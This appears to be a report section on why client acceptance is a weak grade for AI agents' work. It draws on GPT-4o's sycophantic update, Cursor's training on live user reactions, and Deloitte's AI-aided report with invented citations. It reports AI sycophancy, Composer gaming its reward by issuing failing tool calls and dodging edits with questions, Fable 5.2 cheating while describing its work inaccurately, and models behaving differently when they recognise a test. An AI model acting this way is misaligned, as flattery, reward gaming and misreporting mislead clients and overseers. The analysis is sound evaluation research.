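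Luck is a further problem, because a recession can ruin a well-advised factory. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a way to control for luck in simulated businesses. The researchers return a business to a particular morning and let the AI continue from there four times, with the same history and the same random events to come, so any difference in profit comes from the AI's decisions. The parts maker cannot rerun its decade with a different report, so a developer would need results from many similar clients to average out the luck.

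*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. As a next step, it proposes learning from what people do, such as buying, returning or cancelling. A customer may be polite about unhelpful advice and still not buy.

For commissioned work, the equivalent signs might be whether the client used the spreadsheet, paid someone to repair it or hired the agent again. Repairs are probably the most informative, since they usually mean somebody found a fault. Repeat business is easier to record but less reliable. For example, California drivers were more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car.

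## User feedback as the grade: GPT-4o and Cursor

Developers can train AI models on how customers respond to a product. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT, and so did Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. The people giving feedback wanted advice or working code and were not research participants, but their reactions changed the product they were using.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

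OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, each with its own weight. The April update included changes to ChatGPT's memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

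An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs ratings have 10% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main reward still favours candour.

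OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report the effect of the thumbs data alone. Such ratings were already part of how the company normally shaped its models, according to its shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update may therefore have changed how much the ratings counted, and the episode does not prove that they always produce flattery. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

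Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should probably be treated differently. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, because the user may have missed a fault or even liked it.

### Good test results and a few uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

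Some of the experts who chat with each model before release said GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. It went ahead with the release because users had reacted positively, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were a poor check on this update because they measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the product. These scores could have risen whether the answers were better or just more agreeable. The fixed tests did not have this problem, but they did not cover sycophancy well enough to catch it.

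The uneasy testers look wiser in hindsight than they could have at the time. Experts probably have vague doubts about many models that turn out fine, and a company that cancelled a release every time would rarely release anything. But the testers' doubts could have justified a quick extra test, such as showing the model some bad business plans and counting how many it praised.

Users did eventually help expose the problem. OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

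OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy one compliment but start to doubt them all after 20 in a row. The parts maker commissions only one report, so it would not have this chance to become suspicious.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and take its own testers' impressions more seriously. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B tests look good. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should help when users grow tired of flattery, but less when they never recognise it.

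### Flattery that people mistake for good advice

People can fail to recognise flattery even when it concerns their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

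The endorsing replies raised people's ratings of how right they had been by 25% to 62%, depending on the experiment, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10% to 28%. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to go back to it.

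In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same reply but told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement about as much. A client who distrusts AI may likewise rate an AI's report a little lower and still believe it.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so the gap in ratings may partly reflect how much people dislike criticism. In the third experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, and the endorsing chatbot must sometimes have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement, though the standard for judging them was Reddit users' opinion.

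Training can exploit a preference as small as 9% to 15% if it is consistent. Each extra percentage point of sound work changes the acceptance rate by s − f points, which is negative when clients prefer the flawed version. Suppose the parts maker's directors would accept 70% of sound reports that advise against their factory and 80% of flawed reports that recommend it. Raising the share of sound reports by 10 points would then lower acceptance by one point, so training on their verdicts would reward worse work.

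### When the brief is wrong

An agent can also please its client by carrying out a mistaken brief. The parts maker might tell it to assume that a subsidy for electric cars will continue, when the government has already announced that it will end. A report that follows this instruction could have careful forecasts and correct arithmetic and still be useless. A good consultant would question the assumption before starting, or at least show how the results change without it.

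Leaving out bad news is even safer for an agent that seeks approval only because training has rewarded approval. If a large car company plans to start making its own parts, the directors won't notice a missing paragraph about it, because they never knew there should be one. If the agent includes the paragraph, it could lose their goodwill.

Benchmarks that grade by acceptance often give agents little reason to challenge a client. The Remote Labor Index tells agents not to ask questions, and *UpBench* tells its graders to focus on compliance with the listed criteria. *DMAIC-Bench* probably comes closest to testing how agents handle a flawed assignment, and agents there often went ahead on the basis of invalid evidence.

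Models also tend to go along with bad plans in conversation. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal conduct, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on some work and submitting it. On average, the models endorsed the conduct in 47% of the replies that clearly took a side. The models included GPT-4o and others that newer versions have since replaced, and they were giving advice rather than producing a deliverable.

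Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test that uses questions with false premises. A client's mistaken brief is arguably harder to handle, because the error may be one line among many, and correcting it could mean not doing the job the client asked for.

Newer models seem to be less sycophantic. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. But excessively discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common, and an agent that talked the parts maker out of a good factory would be no more useful than a sycophantic one. This comparison covers two models from one developer, so it does not show how the leading companies compare.

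*Honesty & Hallucinations* explains that Anthropic's audits also check for important omissions and for bad behaviour that a model fails to disclose.

An outside test in November 2026 was less reassuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt agents to cheat. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first even the 10% looked like false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. But the code used slightly different numbers from those in the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did. A researcher looking for cheating had almost believed the agent's account, so a client who reads only the covering note is much less likely to notice the problem.

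Models' ability to recognise tests makes all these scores harder to interpret. When peralice added a line to one task saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had barely affected Fable 5.1. peralice calls the experiment very tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, adds that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, though the direction of the influence is unclear. Still, good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence of how a model will behave on ordinary commissions if it can tell the two apart.

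### When a suggestion is worth making

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the model runs every time someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Too many unwanted suggestions were interrupting people's work, so in 2025 Cursor trained the model on live acceptances and rejections. It released new versions frequently to collect reactions to each one.

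The decision behind such a signal takes only seconds. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the method by another team, RLinf. The software records an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes a different edit or does nothing for ten seconds.

Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a points, a rejected one costs b points, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

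p·a − (1 − p)·b.

This is greater than zero only when

p > b / (a + b).

With a = 3 and b = 1, for example, a suggestion has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. If b rises to 3, the threshold becomes 50%. The developer does not have to write rules about when to make no suggestion, because the model can learn this from the rewards.

Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. Suppose programmers had previously accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 750. They would now see 790, accept about 253 and reject about 537, so they would get about as much useful code as before with 28% fewer unwanted suggestions.

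That is an improvement, because interruptions distract programmers. But a model could achieve it just by holding back its weakest suggestions, without writing any better code. Acceptance rates for larger jobs are ambiguous in the same way. An agent, like a consultant, may have very satisfied clients because it turns down every difficult job.

The threshold also concerns the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, not the chance that it is sound. Imagine applying the 25% threshold to the market reports in the earlier example, where clients accept 30% of flawed work. Handing over a report would pay even if the agent knew it was flawed. To prevent this, the threshold has to be higher than f, which means

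b > a·f / (1 − f).

If f is 0.3, the penalty for a rejection must be at least 0.43 times the reward for an acceptance. If better presentation raises f to 0.7, the penalty must be at least 2.33 times the reward. A developer who does not know how often clients accept flawed work cannot tell whether the penalty is high enough. The danger is smaller with Tab, because a programmer can often read a short suggestion properly before accepting it.

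### Avoiding work that users might reject

Cursor later used a similar method on Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer using it. Cursor therefore collects real users' interactions with the current model, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model. It releases the new version if performance does not get significantly worse on a set of tests. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

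In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code improved by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The model's response time also fell by 10.3%, so some users may have complained less because of the shorter wait.

Training on live reactions also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

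The second exploit was harder to tell from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model could not lose points for code it had not written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of edits, which would otherwise have dropped steeply.

Both exploits follow from the rule for suggestions. When the chance of acceptance is below the threshold, anything that scores zero is better than trying. Tab scores zero by showing nothing, which is often what a busy programmer wants. But Composer's users had asked for work, so when Composer avoided it, they were left with a broken response or another question to answer.

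Developers cannot solve this by penalizing all questions, because an agent given a mistaken brief should ask about it. Jackson and colleagues also want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under their reward, making the edit never became more attractive than asking again. Their fix restored the balance between questions and edits, though Composer could ask a stable number of questions and still ask the wrong ones.

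Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training because users with work to do are less forgiving than a benchmark. They say that if the reward really captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. The two exploits were visible because one produced broken commands and the other reduced the number of edits. But code with a hidden flaw would satisfy the user and raise the reward, so this kind of monitoring would record it as a success. GPT-4o's users were also doing real things with ChatGPT, yet their early reactions encouraged OpenAI to release the flattering version.

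### Reactions that take longer to collect

ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools*, a summary of a discussion among Cursor's staff, lists other signals they have considered: whether accepted code "sticks around", whether the user switches to another model, and whether the user leaves the product. Unlike thumbs ratings, which come only from people who click them, these signals cover everyone who uses the product.

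Whether a programmer keeps code is usually better evidence of its quality than whether they first accepted it. If a programmer accepts a function, runs it and deletes it when it crashes, it counts as a success at acceptance but a failure once deleted. It is also harder for an agent to get code kept by being charming, because the programmer has to go on working with it. But, as with merged code, a flaw can survive because nobody has come across it, and programmers also delete sound code when their plans change.

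Waiting longer for feedback also creates a technical problem. Composer's users typically react within an hour, so Cursor can train each version almost entirely on responses to that same version. If feedback took a month to arrive, Cursor would have replaced the model many times by then. Jackson and colleagues say that training on reactions to older versions would be more difficult and would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

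Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours at a time. Users would then give feedback less often, but more clearly, because they would be judging a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This is plausible for software, since the user can run the finished program. But the parts maker's directors already judge a complete outcome and still have no way to check the forecasts.

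## An accepted report that was wrong: Deloitte Australia and the law of acceptance

In July 2025 an Australian government department accepted a consulting report that cited books and articles that do not exist. The department paid for the report and published it, then learned of the errors seven weeks after delivery, when a journalist asked about them. Consultants wrote the report with some help from AI, so it is not the work of an agent alone. But the department later released emails showing what it had checked before delivery, and clients rarely make such records public.

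### The report and the refund

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits, for example by pausing their payments. In December 2024 it hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review whether the system followed the law and the department's policies. CFO Dive reported that the contract was originally worth about A$440,000.

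Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Three days earlier, an official had sent the firm a list of twelve "formatting issues", according to emails released by DEWR. Nine were about broken links in the footnotes and three about page numbers. DEWR took the report and published it. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) gives the month of publication as July, while *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* (Brookes) gives it as August.

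Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed problems in the report's references. On 22 August the Australian Financial Review asked DEWR and Deloitte about several cited works that did not seem to exist. One was a book on Australia's welfare agency, supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Rudge's university. The report cited the book in six footnotes, each with page numbers, but Crawford confirmed that it did not exist.

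Deloitte replied that evening, saying the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the report's substance. It sent DEWR corrected references, which replaced all six citations of the invented book with citations of one real chapter by Crawford and two colleagues, without page numbers. They also replaced an invented article about social security with a real one about the office of the information commissioner. The replacements look more like sources found afterwards than corrections of mistyped titles.

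Five days later the newspaper asked about an error in the main text. The report quoted a judge in a case about robo-debt, an earlier government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The quotation was invented, and the paragraphs the report cited for it did not exist in the court order.

On 2 September Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance has since released. DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse the system's code. But Deloitte's staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of the robo-debt case and to complete and format the citations. The firm had trained them to check AI output against the original sources, but their review had caught only some of the errors.

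DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, objected that Deloitte had never told the department that AI had caused the errors. In a letter of 8 September, released by DEWR, Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, because that payment had depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and agreed to repay the instalment, about 22% of the original price. In a later apology letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed its review and oversight processes.

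The corrected report disclosed the use of AI to analyse code, which led Rudge to argue that nobody could trust its recommendations. If Deloitte's explanation is right, the invented references came from separate work at the end of the project and reveal little about the code analysis. Deloitte and DEWR both maintained that the recommendations were unaffected. But Deloitte based its assurance on its own review, directed by its chief risk officer, which is not independent evidence that the findings were sound.

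### What the client checked

Graded by client acceptance, the report would have passed on the day it was delivered, because the client had seen a draft, asked for small corrections and accepted the finished version. It would probably also have met the Remote Labor Index's standard, which is work that a reasonable client would accept as commissioned.

DEWR's official found the broken links by trying them, but could not catch the invented works this way because they had no links. A made-up book cited with a publisher, year and page range can look more credible than a genuine web page with a stray space in its address.

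After the newspaper's questions, DEWR's staff checked the references one by one. They flagged about a third of the roughly 140 entries in their table for the final report. Many of the faults were small, such as a wrong year or an outdated edition, but there were just over 20 entries that staff could not find or said did not exist. Someone who looked up ten entries at random before delivery would have had a more than 80% chance of finding at least one of these. That check would have required a library catalogue and perhaps an hour, but no knowledge of welfare law.

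There were other clues. The second footnote of Deloitte's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance*, a companion document dated more than two weeks before the final report, already cited the invented book. Two web addresses in the final report also ended in stray fragments such as "+10digital.gov", which sometimes appear in text copied from ChatGPT. Even in their later check, DEWR's staff treated one of these addresses as an ordinary broken link and passed the other.

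Hindsight makes it easy to judge DEWR harshly. The department had paid a large firm for expert assurance, and few clients look up their consultants' footnotes. The code analysis would have been much harder to check than the references, which is why the department needed Deloitte. But faults in the part of a report that a client can check are a reason to examine the rest more closely.

Rudge could examine the report only because it was on a public website. Rudge was also unusually well placed to doubt a book attributed to a colleague at the same university. The parts maker would keep its report on electric vehicles confidential, so no outsider could tell the directors that a source was invented.

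### People who never commissioned the report

DEWR was the client, but the report also mattered to people whose benefits the system could stop. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined whether the government had lawfully used automated processes to cancel job seekers' income support. A flawed review could leave in place a fault that cuts off someone's income, and that person has no say in whether the client accepts the review.

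There is no evidence that the invented references led to a wrongful penalty. Both versions of the report criticised the system for poor documentation, defects and a punitive design that made the effects of errors worse. The invented references more likely harmed the credibility of these criticisms, since anyone who wanted to dismiss them could point to the fake sources. Rishniw warned Deloitte that the errors could undermine the analysis and recommendations. According to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*, DEWR planned to begin restoring the paused penalties from 26 October 2026, after work on legal safeguards, and people facing those penalties need to be able to trust reviews of the system.

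The researchers named in the false citations had not agreed to anything either. The same thing happened in Canada. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes fake studies carrying real researchers' names in a report that the province of Newfoundland and Labrador commissioned from Deloitte on its shortage of nurses and doctors.

The Independent, a local news outlet, investigated that report, which cost C$1.6 million. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that internal emails show Deloitte helping to write the government's response to the investigation. A client that has accepted and published a report may want to defend it, much as Gujarat's factories did not want to expose their auditors. In Australia, by contrast, Deloitte asked DEWR to approve its planned press statement, and the official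 who replied declined to approve or comment on it.

*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a third case, Western Australia's attempt to recover money for a universities report that contained wrong sums as well as fake references. Three reports from one large firm do not show how common such errors are, or whether Deloitte's work is worse than its competitors'. These errors came to light because outsiders could examine the reports, and nobody knows how many similar reports remain unread in clients' files.

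### New rules for consultants

When Deloitte delivered its report, the Australian government had model contract clauses for consultants who use AI, but they were not mandatory (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). The Department of Finance has since changed the standard forms for hiring management consultants. According to its notice about the new forms, the client must now say whether it consents to the use of AI. If it does, consultants may use only the systems it approves, and they must check the output and keep detailed records. The government also planned a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*.

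The records could be the most useful requirement, because a client that later finds an invented source can use them to trace how it got into the report. The duty to check AI output changes less, because Deloitte had already trained its staff to do that. None of these requirements obliges the client to look up any references before accepting a report.

The Department of Finance still relies on clients' opinions to measure consultants' performance. Under its *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026), services must meet the client's requirements "to the satisfaction of the entity", and Finance judges this by surveying client agencies. If Finance had surveyed DEWR in July 2025, Deloitte might have scored well.

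The same weakness affected Finance's search for other faulty reports. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) describes how Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask whether it had concerns. An agency that had not checked the references in Deloitte's work would have had no concerns to raise. Finance also asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors had not gone undetected elsewhere. That was a better question, but the answer would again come from the supplier.

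### Whose satisfaction counts

Courts were deciding what acceptance means long before people began grading AI agents. The rules below are American, so they did not govern Deloitte's contract, but they deal with the same problems.

Some contracts require payment only if the client is satisfied. For a portrait, courts usually take this literally. A client who honestly dislikes the picture can refuse it, even if everyone else admires it, but cannot pretend to dislike it to avoid paying. For work that other people can judge, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in the client's position would be satisfied. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, favors this test in section 228 wherever it is practicable. The parties can still choose the client's personal satisfaction as the test if they make that clear.

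*Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1983, is a good example. Morin had put up aluminium walls for an extension to a General Motors factory. The finish did not look uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle, and General Motors' representative rejected it. The main contractor replaced the walls and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

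The contract made the owner's decision on artistic effect final and also let the owner judge the quality of materials and workmanship. The court still applied the reasonable-person test, and Morin got its money. The court doubted that the parties had meant Morin's payment to depend on taste, since the building was an ordinary factory and a perfectly matched finish was hard to achieve with that kind of aluminium.

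A grader could divide the parts maker's report in the same way, and judge the tone of the summary by the directors' honest opinion and the forecasts by a reasonable buyer's standard. But this only determines whose standard applies. A reasonable person who did not look up the references would have been satisfied with Deloitte's report in July and dissatisfied in August, so the law also needs rules about when a client can change its mind.

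### Taking acceptance back

Acceptance is important but not always final under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state. Under section 2-606, a buyer accepts goods by approving them after a reasonable chance to inspect, by failing to reject them in time, or by treating them as its own. Under section 2-607, the buyer must then pay for the goods, can no longer reject them, and has to prove any defect in a dispute.

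Section 2-608 allows a buyer to revoke acceptance if a defect substantially reduces the goods' value to that buyer. This applies when the buyer accepted the goods without discovering the defect, either because it was hard to find or because the seller's assurances encouraged acceptance. It also applies when the buyer knew about the defect and reasonably expected the seller to fix it, but the seller did not. The buyer must revoke within a reasonable time after they discovered the defect, or should have discovered it, and before the goods have substantially changed for any reason other than the defect.

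US federal purchasing rules are stricter with the buyer. Under FAR 52.246-2, a standard clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is final except for latent defects (those a reasonable inspection would have missed), fraud, "gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or anything else the contract provides for. Such a mistake is a serious error that misleads the government into accepting the work, even if the contractor did not intend to deceive. If an exception applies, the government can demand a repair, a replacement or a partial refund.

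These rules could lead to different results in a case like DEWR's, though only by analogy, since both were written for goods and a consulting report is mainly a service. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the client could argue that it relied on an expert firm's assurances. Under the federal clause, the supplier could argue that looking up ten references is a reasonable inspection, so the defect was not latent. The client would then have to show fraud or a gross mistake.

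DEWR had a simpler route to a refund because its payment terms tied the last instalment to the professional quality of the final report. They tied only that instalment to quality, so DEWR could not easily recover more. Officials said in December 2025 that they might seek more if Finance found that Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers.

### A grade that can be revoked

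An evaluator of AI agents could borrow from these rules by treating acceptance at delivery as a provisional grade that becomes final after a set period, unless someone finds a serious defect that was present at delivery. It should matter little whether the client could have found the defect earlier. Contract law has to consider this because suppliers need to know when their fee is secure, but an evaluator mainly wants to know whether the work was sound.

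The period has to be long enough for defects to surface. The newspaper's first questions reached DEWR 49 days after the date on the final report, so with a 30-day period, Deloitte's report would have counted as a confirmed success. A longer period delays the final results, but evaluators could publish the provisional rate at once and revise it later, as statistical agencies do with economic growth figures.

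Only defects that existed at delivery should be grounds for revoking the grade. A forecast that mixed incompatible definitions would qualify even if the parts maker's factory prospered, but a recession that ruined the factory would not.

The defect should also substantially reduce the work's value to the client, which a misspelt name would not do. Deloitte could argue that its fake references did not do so either, since the recommendations stayed the same. But DEWR had commissioned the review to give assurance about a system that people already distrusted, and the fake references made the review much less useful for that purpose. The same references in an internal background note might have done little harm.

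It would help to record what the client knew when it accepted the work. A client that knowingly accepts a cheap report with rough charts should not be able to revoke the grade because of them. But if it accepted the report on the understanding that the agent would fix the charts, and the agent did not, revoking the grade would be fair.

Concealment needs a separate rule with no deadline. Otherwise an agent could keep a good grade by hiding a defect until the period ended. Intent is hard to establish, especially for an AI system, so the rule could apply to any materially false statement about how the agent did the work, such as a claim to have read files it never opened. An evaluator can check such a claim against the records.

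Deloitte's case would be difficult under this rule. Its staff used AI on the citations without telling DEWR, contrary to the firm's policy, and the firm wrongly told DEWR in its first reply that the errors were only in the footnotes and references. But the released documents do not show that anyone meant to deceive DEWR. A rule based on false statements would cover the first reply even if its writer believed it.

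### Auditing 20 of 100 accepted reports

A period for revoking grades does little good unless someone looks for defects during that time. Suppose clients have accepted 100 market reports from an agent. An evaluator picks 20 at random and pays an analyst to trace the sources and redo the main calculations. The analyst finds serious latent defects in three of them.

Revoking only those three grades would leave 97 successes, which is almost certainly too many, because nobody has checked the other 80 reports. If 15% of those are also defective, that adds another 12, so the best estimate is that 85 of the 100 accepted reports are sound.

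Finding three defective reports in a random audit of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 35 defective reports among the 100, so anywhere from 65 to 95 could be sound. The interval excludes totals that would make this result too unlikely. If only four reports were defective, the audit would find three or more just 2.4% of the time, and if 36 were defective, it would find three or fewer just 2.3% of the time.

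The evaluator can then correct the agent's overall score. If A is the acceptance rate and d is the share of accepted work with serious defects, the corrected rate is

A × (1 − d).

If the agent had delivered 125 reports to get its 100 acceptances, its acceptance rate would be 80%. The corrected rate would be 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, with a range from 52% to 76%. An agent with a 75% acceptance rate and very few latent defects could easily be better. The corrected rate still counts every rejected report as a failure, so it underestimates the share of sound work if clients rejected any sound reports.

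| | Provisional | Corrected estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reports among the 100 accepted | 100 | 85 | 65–95 |
| Success rate across all 125 delivered | 80% | 68% | 52%–76% |

Even if the analyst had found nothing wrong in any of the 20 reports, up to 12 of the 100 could still be defective, with 95% confidence. Auditing 50 reports instead of 20 would roughly halve the width of the confidence range, but would cost two and a half times as much.

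The calculation also assumes that the analyst finds every serious defect in the audited reports. If the analyst catches only three-quarters of them, the estimate rises from 15 defective reports to 20. To measure the catch rate, the evaluator could plant known errors in some of the reports, including invented references without links.
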